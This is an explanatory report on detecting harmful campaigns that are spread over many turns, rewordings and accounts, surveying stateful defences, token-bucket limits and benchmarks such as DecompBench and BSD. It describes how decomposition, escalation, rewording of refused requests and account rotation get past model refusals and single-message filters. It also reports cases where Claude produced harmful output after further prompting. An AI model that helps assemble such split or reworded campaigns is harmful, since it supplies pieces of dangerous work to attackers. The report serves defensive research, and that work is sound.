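# Semantic rate limiting: detecting harmful campaigns spread over many turns, phrasings and accounts

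## What semantic rate limiting is

Semantic rate limiting is a safeguard for services that offer a language model to outside users. It caps the activity a service allows towards one apparent purpose, however the user words the requests. An ordinary rate limit, called a volume limit in this report, counts requests or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and ignores what the requests are about.

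Job fraud shows the problem. Someone who wants a remote job under a false identity asks a chatbot for a cover letter, and later for help with likely interview questions. Honest applicants ask for both every day, and a model that helps them will help the fraudster too. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from a report on real fraudsters who used language models at each step of recruitment. No single request reveals the fraud, and even the full set might look like an ordinary job hunt until someone notices that one user is preparing several candidates with different names.

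A campaign is all the requests that one adversary makes towards one harmful aim. In some campaigns, the adversary splits the aim into pieces that look harmless, which is called decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives decomposition a formal condition, which is that the requests q₁ to qₖ together are enough for the harmful aim h, but no single qᵢ is. The tasks tested in the paper have between three and thirteen pieces, with a median of seven. In other campaigns, the adversary rewords one refused request until some version passes.

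"Semantic rate limiting" is a descriptive name rather than a settled term, and a reader who searches for it will miss most of the research. Brown and Sabbaghi's group write of "stateful defenses", where "state" is the computing term for a stored record. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, uses "stateful monitoring". OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes a control named "unwanted input series handling" in its *Input threats* guidance, for suspicious patterns across several inputs. Its "rate limit" is a separate control that caps how often someone may use the model.

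Most of the research describes a detector that blocks a request, a group of requests or a user once enough evidence has built up, which is not quite a quota. OpenAI uses something closer to a quota for ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and its API. Its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explained in June 2026 that a high volume of recent requests rated as potentially risky by its systems can trigger extra automated checks on an account. These checks may temporarily run on everything the account sends, including requests unrelated to biology or security. They end once recent activity falls, and new risky activity prolongs them.

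### How requests reach a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and users reach it through a chat page or through software that calls the provider's programming interface (API). Each request contains a list of messages from the user and the model. The model keeps nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the caller by default resends the full conversation each time, with the new message at the end. Chat applications do this without the user seeing it. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", though both companies can also store the conversation so that the caller doesn't have to resend it.

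A turn is one user message and its reply, a session is one conversation, and an account is the identity under which the service records a user's sessions. Every model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for a single request, limits how long a session can grow, because the conversation so far and the reply must both fit inside it.

The caller supplies the conversation history in a request, and according to Anthropic's instructions, a developer may write the earlier assistant messages instead of using the model's own. A defender therefore can't assume that the transcript in a request matches the service's own log of earlier exchanges, and the service controls only the log.

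An account may belong to one person, or to a company whose product passes on requests from thousands of customers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* therefore recommends that such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the end user that contains no personal details. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that without it, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access because of one customer's suspicious activity. The identifier provides linkage, the general term for a service's ability to tell that several sessions or accounts belong to one party.

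### Decisions with and without a record

A safety classifier is a program that checks traffic for forbidden content while the main model works. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers running side by side, each looking for one kind of violation. They are Claude models, prompted or specially trained for the task. When one detects a violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Anthropic can also warn users or close their accounts over patterns of violations.

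The yes-or-no decision is often based on a score. In the set-up that Pramod and colleagues use, a monitor (any model or program that scores traffic for signs of misuse) rates suspicion from 1 to 10, and the service steps in the first time the score reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more misuse but also flags more innocent traffic.

The formal distinction on which everything else rests comes from Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. Let xₜ be the t-th request to arrive. A stateless classifier computes its decision from that request alone:

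C(xₜ) ∈ {0, 1}, where 1 means "reject".

Nothing that came before can change the result. A stateful classifier has a second input, the record S that the service has built up from earlier requests, and after each decision it brings the record up to date:

Cₛ(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁) ∈ {0, 1}, and then Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

U is the update rule, which the defender designs, and the record S₀ at the start is empty.

A volume limit is already stateful by this definition. Its record is a count, U adds one for every request, and Cₛ returns 1 when the count passes the quota. A semantic limit changes U so that what a request adds to the record depends on the request's meaning or on how risky it looks.

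Whether a classifier that remembers the whole conversation counts as stateless depends on what xₜ includes. Brown and colleagues (2026) define xₜ as the new request together with the conversation so far, so a classifier can read forty turns and still be stateless, because it starts afresh with the next session. Other authors use xₜ for the latest message alone. By their definition, the same forty turns are a record, and a classifier that reads them is not stateless.

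### What the record covers and what it holds

A service's record can cover one conversation, one account, or all its traffic. If the job fraudster asks for the letter and the interview answers in one chat, a record of that conversation contains the whole campaign. If they open a new chat for each request, the service needs a record of the account. If they use a new account for each request, only a record of all traffic will contain the whole campaign.

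Each wider span is harder for the defender to monitor. Keeping a record for each account requires linking requests to the same user, and the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues assumes the defender can do this through a stable identifier. Their 2026 paper drops that assumption, lets the attacker open new accounts at will, and compares every request with earlier ones from all other users. Sabolić and colleagues give their defender no account information, only a stream of requests. When all traffic is in one record, though, the attacker's requests are mixed with those of many innocent people, and the defender's main task becomes telling them apart.

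The record can store requests in groups whose members mean nearly the same thing. This works well against an attacker who rewords one refused request, since a hundred variants will collect in the same group. It is less effective against the job fraud, because a cover letter and an interview answer resemble each other only loosely.

The alternative is to record accumulated risk, a running score that every request adds to, whatever its subject. If a filter rejects any message that scores 0.8 or more, the fraudster's four requests, at 0.3 each, all pass. But together they score 1.2, so a cap of 1 on the running total would stop the fourth. The weakness is that an honest person who asks a lot of questions in a sensitive field also accumulates points. The two kinds of record are easy to combine. Brown and Bhargav's team, for example, sort requests into groups by similarity and then add up the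 highest suspicion scores in each group.

### Similarity of meaning as a number

To sort requests by meaning, a service has to measure how alike two texts are. A model trained for the purpose turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Real embeddings usually run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two are enough for the arithmetic, so imagine these:

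- a = (4, 3), "Write a cover letter for a remote programming job"
- b = (3, 4), "Draft an application for a developer post, working from home"
- c = (4, −3), "How long should I boil an egg?"

Each pair defines an arrow from the origin. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lengths. All three arrows have length 5, since 4² + 3² = 25.

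cos(a, b) = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

cos(a, c) = (4 × 4 + 3 × (−3)) / (5 × 5) = 7/25 = 0.28

A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The arrows' lengths don't affect the value, so (8, 6) would score exactly 1 against a.

A cluster is a group of requests whose embeddings lie close together. In the defence that Sabolić's team tested, a new request joins the cluster whose average embedding is most similar to its own, if the similarity is at least 0.6. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster. The two job requests above end up in the same cluster, with an average embedding of (3.5, 3.5). The egg request has a similarity of 0.14 to that average, so it goes in a different cluster. The 0.6 threshold is only meaningful for the embedding model in use, because another model would space the same texts differently.

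Cosine similarity is a standard tool, and OWASP lists it among its recommended measures for text, but it doesn't capture the motive behind a text. An honest applicant's request for a cover letter has practically the same embedding as a fraudster's. This mattered less for the first stateful defences, which protected image classifiers. Sabolić and colleagues point out that only attackers sent those classifiers long runs of near-identical inputs, so a defender could flag a user for that alone. Chatbots, however, routinely receive similar requests from people with ordinary purposes. A crowded cluster of requests is therefore a reason to look more closely, and the defence Sabolić and colleagues study passes it to a second language model, which decides whether the requests together amount to an attack.

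### Recall and false-positive rate

Two rates describe how well any such defence works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. A defence that stops 40 of 50 campaigns and flags 30 of 10,000 innocent conversations has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

Recall and the false-positive rate mean little without each other, since a filter that rejects everything has perfect recall. Researchers usually fix a tolerable false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10% of benign conversations to be flagged, which is high for a service with millions of users. They avoid F1, a common summary score, because it depends on the proportion of harmful cases in the test, and misuse is far rarer in real traffic than in misuse benchmarks.

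Recall alone also doesn't show whether the defence caught a campaign in time. In their 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the defence denies any one of its harmful requests, even a late one, so they also count how many turns the attacker completed before the first denial.

The papers count in different units, so their figures are not interchangeable. Brown and Bhargav's group reports false positives as a share of benign conversations and Sabolić's group as a share of single requests, while the 2025 benchmark classifies whole users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand, at random. About 2% of twenty-message conversations will then contain a false alarm, as will the histories of 63% of users who send a thousand messages. Real mistakes tend to cluster on certain subjects, so fewer users would encounter one, but those who work on these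 subjects would encounter many.

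## How one harmful aim is spread out

An adversary can spread a harmful aim over the turns of one conversation, over requests that each look harmless, over many wordings of one refused request, or over several sessions and accounts. Most campaigns that developers have described combine at least two of these patterns. Each pattern leaves different evidence, so a defence built for one can miss another completely.

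### Escalation inside one conversation

In escalation, the user starts with harmless requests and moves in small steps towards what the service forbids. Each request looks like a natural follow-up to the last answer, so a question the model would refuse as an opening message can seem reasonable after twenty turns on the same subject.

Spreading a harmful aim over the turns of one conversation is the easiest pattern to observe, because one transcript contains every step. The transcript doesn't show where the user is heading, though, because a curious student also moves from general questions to specific ones, and the student's first several turns may be identical to an adversary's.

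Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, locate the harm at the earliest turn where the model's next answer, combined with its earlier ones, would give the user enough to act on. A bland question can therefore be the dangerous one if its answer supplies the last missing piece. A defender who steps in before that turn refuses people who were only exploring, but after it the model has already given the answer.

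Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a user tied to a Russian state-media operation produced claims that Claude, Anthropic's model, flagged as unverified. The user then told Claude to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Editors routinely ask for firmer sentences, so the instruction looks bad only when read alongside Claude's earlier warning.

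### Decomposition into harmless-looking requests

When an adversary splits a task into smaller ones, the defender sees a series of ordinary requests. The plan that connects them can stay on the adversary's own computer, along with the finished product.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a handful. The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions). The software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined results from multiple sessions.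 Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the operators told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

Anthropic attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, according to Anthropic's shorter account, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. After detecting it, investigators spent ten days mapping its extent and banned accounts as they found them. Mapping a campaign like this means joining evidence from many sessions, but Anthropic doesn't explain how its staff did that or how much of the work was automatic. The case is good evidence that split tasks can get past a model's own judgement, but much weaker evidence that a service can link the pieces of a less active campaign.

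In one of the September 2026 cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses and to hide where they were going. The manager asked for supplier searches, price quotes and tender documents. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. The formal condition for decomposition is that no single request is enough to achieve the harmful aim, but a single request can still reveal that aim.

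Some of the pieces may never reach the service, so even a complete record of its traffic would lack them. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than twenty dating apps and used Claude to converse as invented people, at least 4,700 of them in two weeks. Other providers' models made the pictures and wrote suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to take part. Within any one exchange, Claude's part looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the payments or the deception.

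### Rephrasing a refused request

The defender has an initial advantage against iterative rephrasing because the refused request is on record and shows what the user wants. But people also reword innocent requests that a filter has wrongly refused, so the record doesn't show why the user persists.

Anthropic found this in an operation that sold election manipulation in Malaysia and had about a thousand fake accounts on X. When Claude refused a request, the user negotiated milder wording and kept building the same capability. In another case, a user in China asked for a weekly report of the kind local security services use to suppress unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

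Those users seem to have adjusted their requests by hand. An AI laboratory varied its requests on a much larger scale, testing more than twelve thousand, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic tries to keep this reasoning, the working text that the model writes before its answer, from competitors because they can train their own models on it. The vast majority of the attempts failed. The laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. A defender who watches for runs of refusals would have had the best chance of detecting the laboratory during the test, since the later campaign started from methods that had already succeeded.

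### Spreading over sessions and accounts

In distribution, an adversary spreads requests across sessions or accounts, and can combine this with rewording or decomposition. The defender sees a short and perhaps ordinary history in each session or account, but not how these histories are linked.

An Iranian user who developed spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran worked through free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. According to Anthropic, the safeguards "performed less consistently" once the user broke up the work and continued it in later, smaller sessions. The company gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the drop is unknown. A group in northern Yemen developing guidance software for rockets and missiles also split its work so that no single session revealed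 the full intent. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all.

Other campaigns spread repetitive work thinly across many accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, using a program that requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or 100 batches, which is three or four per account if the user spread them evenly. A limit on each account's volume would be unlikely to catch so few. But the batches all had the same format, so a defender could have looked for it across accounts.

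Two much larger campaigns show how thinly requests can be spread. In both, according to Anthropic, Chinese companies collected Claude's answers to train their own models. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) calculates the daily rates. The first campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, sent more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months. That is several hundred per account per day, and a fixed prompt shared by all the accounts linked them. The second was a relay, a service that passes on other people's requests. Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is about six per account per day, fewer than many ordinary users send, and the customers had written the requests for their own purposes. The paper treats relays as the hard case for detection, though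 its simulations did not include one.

Conversely, several parties can share one account. Anthropic investigated an account over a grant application for virus research, and the account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had drafted the application in about an hour, while the account as a whole exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account's history would have made little sense to a defender who read it as one person's work.

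Researchers have also staged distributed attacks. Brown and colleagues tested their monitor on cyberattacks that ran in sessions from different user accounts.

### Similar and dissimilar requests

An adversary who rewords a request has to keep its meaning, because the answer to a different question would be no use to them. A defence that compares meanings well should therefore recognise the variants as similar, whether they come from one account or fifty.

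Decomposed pieces have no such tie, because each does a different part of the job and the parts can be about anything. The Moscow buyer's five lines of work concerned magnetic sensors, wafers for solar cells, oxygen systems for aircrew, a hospital for a National Guard unit, and encryption systems. An embedding model would probably place the oxygen systems nearer to some hospital's innocent order than to the encryption systems. Decomposed pieces are connected by how the adversary uses them, often because the result of one is needed for the next.

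A limit that counts similar requests may never count past one if a task is split into six unrelated pieces. Loosening the definition of similarity doesn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to group a request about oxygen systems with one about encryption would also group them with many strangers' requests.

Innocent traffic can show either pattern. Similarity alone doesn't prove an attack, for the reason Sabolić and colleagues give, and almost every customer's history is a set of unrelated, harmless-looking requests.

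Requests in a decomposed or distributed campaign may still resemble each other, as with Alibaba's fixed prompt and the standard batches from Bangladesh. Both came from automation, which reuses the same text because it is convenient. A defender can't count on this resemblance when someone writes each request afresh.

### What the case reports leave out

Developers can only report the campaigns they know about. Anthropic warns that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its broader study covers 832 accounts, but only ones it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can calculate recall from such reports without a count of the campaigns that went undetected. The reports also omit the number of innocent users whom investigators examined, so they give no false-positive rate.

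The reports probably overrepresent careless adversaries. The espionage campaign ran faster than any human team could. Iranian propaganda officials hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that disguise where a connection comes from), but repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. Someone who patiently sent a few dull requests a week would be less likely to appear in a report.

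The September report also contains some direct evidence of late discovery. Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in it after outside tips, one from an investigative project that tracks the Wagner Group and the other from OpenAI. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently not caught either one by then. The reports also don't show how common each pattern is, because an adversary who split a task well enough may have left nothing for investigators to classify.

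### DecompBench: whole tasks against split ones

In a benchmark, researchers know about every attempt, including the successful ones. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav built one, DecompBench, in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026). It has 253 harmful tasks that agents have to carry out in a simulated workplace with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. The BSD benchmark in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) uses questions instead. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of DecompBench's tasks, and the rest include data theft and harassment.

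The team designed the tasks to be divisible. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph of steps with arrows showing which steps need another's output. They then filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. A language model used the finished descriptions to produce three to nine subtasks per task, with an average of six and a total of 1,522.

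To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues ran each one through three guard models, which are safety classifiers, without including the whole task or the neighbouring subtasks. On average, the guard models classified between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks as benign. A human annotator labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the guard models on 95% to 99% of them, depending on the model.

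The disguise usually worked, but not always. If 3% of subtasks are flagged, independently of one another, then about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶) contain at least one flagged subtask.

Seven agents then attempted every task, first as a whole and then in pieces. Between pieces, the researchers cleared the conversation history to imitate an adversary who uses a different account each time. Only the agent's changes to the simulated workplace carried over. A task counted as complete if it passed all its checks, most of which were automatic tests of the result, such as whether a certain database row existed. The percentages below are shares of the 253 tasks, and a split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its pieces.

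| Agent | Whole: refused | Whole: completed | Split: refused | Split: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |

Six of the seven agents went from completing almost none of the tasks to completing between 43% and 68%. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake, such as writing a malformed command, rather than because it refused. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies, partly because they refused more often. Kothamasu and colleagues also attribute failures in these two models to overthinking.

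Splitting a task also makes it easier, so not all of the rise in completed tasks can be attributed to hidden intent. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused relatively few tasks even when it saw them whole. It completed 16% of all whole tasks, or about 21% of those it didn't refuse, and 32% of tasks given in pieces. Since splitting had so few refusals to remove, much of that gain probably came from shorter and simpler instructions. The other agents refused around nine in ten whole tasks, so we can't separate the two effects for them.

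The researchers also ran a small Llama model with its safety training removed. It didn't refuse any of the whole tasks, but it didn't complete any either, which suggests why an adversary would bother to deceive a stronger model. They didn't test it on the split versions, where it might have done better. No outside monitor checked any of the agents, so the completion rates apply to a service whose only defence is the model's own refusals.

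## Why request limits and single-message filters miss these campaigns

A commercial service normally adds a request limit and a safety classifier to the model's own refusals. A harmful task split into smaller requests can get past both, because it may need only a few requests and each may look harmless.

### The token bucket

The standard way to limit volume is an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to send something and have nothing to do with tokens of text, so "permits" is the clearer word. The operator chooses two numbers, the bucket's capacity b and its refill rate r. The procedure is then as follows:

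1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. New permits arrive at the rate r. When the bucket is full, any further permits are lost.
3. When a request arrives and there is at least one permit, the service removes one and lets the request through.
4. If there is less than one permit, the service rejects the request and leaves the bucket as it was.

A bucket with b = 3 and r = 1 permit per second starts full. Four requests arrive together, so three pass and the fourth fails. After 1.5 seconds the bucket has 1.5 permits, and another request passes, leaving half a permit. At 2 seconds the bucket is back to one permit, and another request passes. The user has sent five successful requests in two seconds.

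No user of that bucket could have sent more. In any period of length T, there are at most b permits already in the bucket and at most rT new ones. Each successful request uses one permit, so the service admits at most b + rT requests. *RFC 2211* (Wroclawski, 1997), a specification for internet traffic, sets the same bound on the amount of data a sender may transmit.

The capacity b allows short bursts, but over a long period the number of requests admitted depends almost entirely on the refill rate r. A limit of 60 requests a minute, or one per second, admits 86,400 requests a day, plus at most one bucketful. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that the company's API uses a token bucket and that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one per second, so a short burst can fail even when the minute's total is below 60.

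In a common variant, each permit stands for one token of text, and a request removes one permit for each token it uses, so a request containing a whole book removes far more than a one-line question. But when a request arrives, nobody knows how long the reply will be. Anthropic limits input and output separately and counts the output while the model produces it. Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting*, a guide to software that passes a company's requests on to model providers, recommends deducting the tokens after the response, so the last request can exceed the limit.

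Companies use these limits mainly to share out a costly resource. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for them: preventing abuse (such as flooding the API to overload it), giving everyone fair access and managing total load. Apache APISIX's *ai-rate-limiting*, a gateway manual, also mentions fair allocation and excessive load. Envoy's guide focuses more on cost, and its sample settings allow each user 5,000 tokens an hour on a cheap model and 1,000 on an expensive one. Counting requests or tokens is enough for all of these purposes.

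### Volume says little about purpose

A harmful task may need very few requests. The split tasks in DecompBench had six pieces on average, and the BSD benchmark, described below, allows an attacker twelve calls per question, which take about twelve seconds at 60 requests a minute. A coding agent doing harmless work may send a new request after every file it reads and every test it runs, which can add up to thousands a day.

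Lowering the limit therefore blocks legitimate heavy users before it blocks an attacker who sends only a few requests. An agent that makes 5,000 evenly spaced requests a day starts having requests rejected once the limit falls below about 3.5 a minute. Stopping an attacker who needs twelve requests in a day would require a daily limit below twelve, which is over 7,200 times stricter than 60 a minute. Hardly anyone could use such a service, and the attacker could still finish the next day.

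Real limits are much looser than 60 requests a minute. Anthropic's standard limits range from 1,000 to 13,000 a minute, depending on the model and the customer's tier. Other limits often take effect sooner. On the lowest standard tier, a customer may send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests a minute but only 500,000 uncached input tokens, an average of 125 per request at full speed. The tier also caps spending at $500 a month. A dozen short questions would use very little of any of these limits. Even the 2025 espionage campaign, which often made several requests per second at its peak, would have stayed within a limit of 1,000 a minute if "several" means fewer than sixteen.

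Anthropic also has a "ramp limit", which restricts how fast a customer's use of a model can grow. It can reject requests after a sudden surge even when the customer is below the ordinary limits. A campaign that starts at full speed would trigger it, but so would a successful product launch.

### What volume limits are good for

Volume limits work against attacks that need very many attempts. OWASP gives the example of an attack that takes 10,000 interactions. At one a minute, it lasts about a week, which gives the defender time to notice. OWASP says limits slow attacks rather than prevent them, and that attacks needing only one or a few tries "remain unaffected".

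Attacks vary widely in how many queries they need. According to OWASP, someone trying to fool a model they know nothing about typically needs thousands of queries, while someone with full knowledge of the model needs roughly a tenth as many. An attacker who can practise on a similar model elsewhere may need no trial queries on the real one. Rewording a refused request until a filter lets it through also takes repeated attempts, so a volume limit can at least slow it down.

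The delay shrinks if the attacker can spread the work over many accounts. The networking textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the rule that N senders, each with refill rate r and capacity b, can together send as much as one sender with rate Nr and capacity Nb. With 100 accounts, the week-long attack in OWASP's example takes 100 minutes. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged several hundred exchanges per account per day, less than 1% of what a limit of 60 a minute would allow.

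A volume limit is therefore only as strong as the obstacles to opening another account. OWASP recommends making accounts harder to create, for example through identity checks. Anthropic applies its limits to whole organisations and may give new ones lower limits, which it describes as part of preventing fraud and abuse. Lower limits would force someone who needs a million requests to open many accounts or build up a history first, but they wouldn't stop someone who needs only twelve.

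OWASP also suggests capping the total traffic from all users, which attackers can't evade by opening more accounts. But once traffic reaches the cap, the service has to turn away innocent users too, because the count doesn't show whose requests are harmful.

### The same request from two people

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains why a filter that reads messages one at a time can't be a complete remedy. If an attacker and a student send the same request, a stateless classifier has to treat them alike, however good it is. Blocking the request may harm the student, and answering it may give the attacker a necessary piece.

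The student's request is a matched benign request, an innocent request for the same piece of help that the attacker needs. Brown and colleagues cite a real case close to this. In January 2025, a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT in his preparations. Among other things, he had asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which many people ask before a holiday.

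This argument holds completely only when the two requests are the same. In practice, an attacker's pieces may contain traces of the original task, such as an odd combination of details, that a good filter might detect. How often a filter does so is an empirical question.

Guard models have done poorly so far. In DecompBench, they let through nearly all of the pieces. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four guard models on 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, showing them first only the opening step of each task and then more and more of it. They flagged under 5% of the opening steps. Even with all the steps joined together, the best model flagged only 27% of the tasks. All of the tasks were harmful, so the test doesn't show how many innocent ones the models would have flagged.

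### BSD: how much a strong model helps an attacker

Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), measures how much a well-guarded model helps someone who already has a weaker one. The attacker runs a weak model with no safety training on their own computer and has access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a forbidden question into related ones. The strong model answers the ones it doesn't refuse, and the weak model uses those answers to attempt the original question.

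The benchmark's measure is called uplift. For a set of tasks T,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If a weak model gets 30% of the questions right by itself and 50% with help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. An attacker who gets the right answer gains nothing from the strong model if the weak one already knew it.

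Uplift only makes sense for questions that are hard for the weak model and that the strong one refuses. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more harmful versions of questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and applied three filters to 4,800 candidates. Three strong models that didn't refuse had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227. Finally, weak models had to get it wrong in at least four runs out of five, which left 50 biology questions. On another set of 15 cybersecurity questions, the strong models refused less and the attacker gained less.

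An answer counts as correct if the three models agreed on it, and no biologist checked the answers. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also far short of building a working weapon, so the scores measure access to information that models refuse to give rather than completed harm.

The researchers compared splitting with four kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table gives the percentage of the fifty questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures. Qwen2.5-7B was the weak model that split the questions, and the last column shows the results after the researchers trained it to split them better.

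| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split | Split, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly and resisted jailbreaks best. Jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions anyway. The trained version of splitting beat the best jailbreak on three of the seven models.

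The rise from 1% to 51% on GPT-5 overstates the uplift, because the attacker could have guessed some answers. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored close to chance, which is about 25% if every question has four options, so the uplift was roughly 20 to 26 points. Qwen scored around 30% when it answered its own split questions. By that stricter comparison, GPT-5's answers added some 15 to 20 points, which is still a lot for a model that refused almost every question in its original form.

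GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, so the pieces looked less innocent than those in DecompBench, where most agents refused few of the split tasks. The attacks still worked because an attacker can learn enough from the answers even when half the pieces are refused. The refusals are also evidence of a campaign, but a filter that keeps no record of earlier messages can't use them.

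In DecompBench, part of the gain probably came from the tasks being easier once split. BSD checked for this effect with the original WMDP questions, which strong models answer willingly. Splitting those questions gave worse results than asking them directly, so the gain on BSD must have come from getting past refusals.

The uplift depends heavily on the attacker's own model. The researchers repeated the test with larger open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78%. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from a starting score of 34%, which was low partly because it refused some of the questions. As open-weight models improve, these fifty questions become a weaker test of what a guarded model adds, so a fair test would need harder ones.

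All seven strong models in the table have been superseded. Anthropic's current list of limits, for instance, includes no Claude model older than the 4.5 generation. The scores are a poor guide to today's models, but Kothamasu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.

### How well a filter recognised the pieces

Brown and colleagues also tested whether Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, could recognise the attacker's prompts one at a time. They counted prompts made from the refused BSD questions as harmful and prompts made in the same way from WMDP questions as harmless, since leading models almost never refuse WMDP questions.

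The results are in AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, so AUC describes a detector without fixing a threshold. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

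| Llama Guard 3 | Split questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After targeted training | 0.76 | 0.89 |

As released, the filter was only slightly better than chance at recognising split questions. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the harmful and harmless prompts. This favoured the defender, because the same attacking model had produced both the training and test prompts. A real service wouldn't have a labelled sample of its attackers' prompts, and questions split another way might look different. Even so, the trained filter recognised split questions only a little better than the untrained one had recognised jailbreaks.

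An AUC of 0.76 can overstate how useful a filter is, because it includes performance at thresholds that no service could use. The researchers also report precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. When one prompt in a hundred was harmful, a filter that judged each prompt separately and caught 90% of the harmful ones had a precision of 1.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 60% of the harmless prompts.

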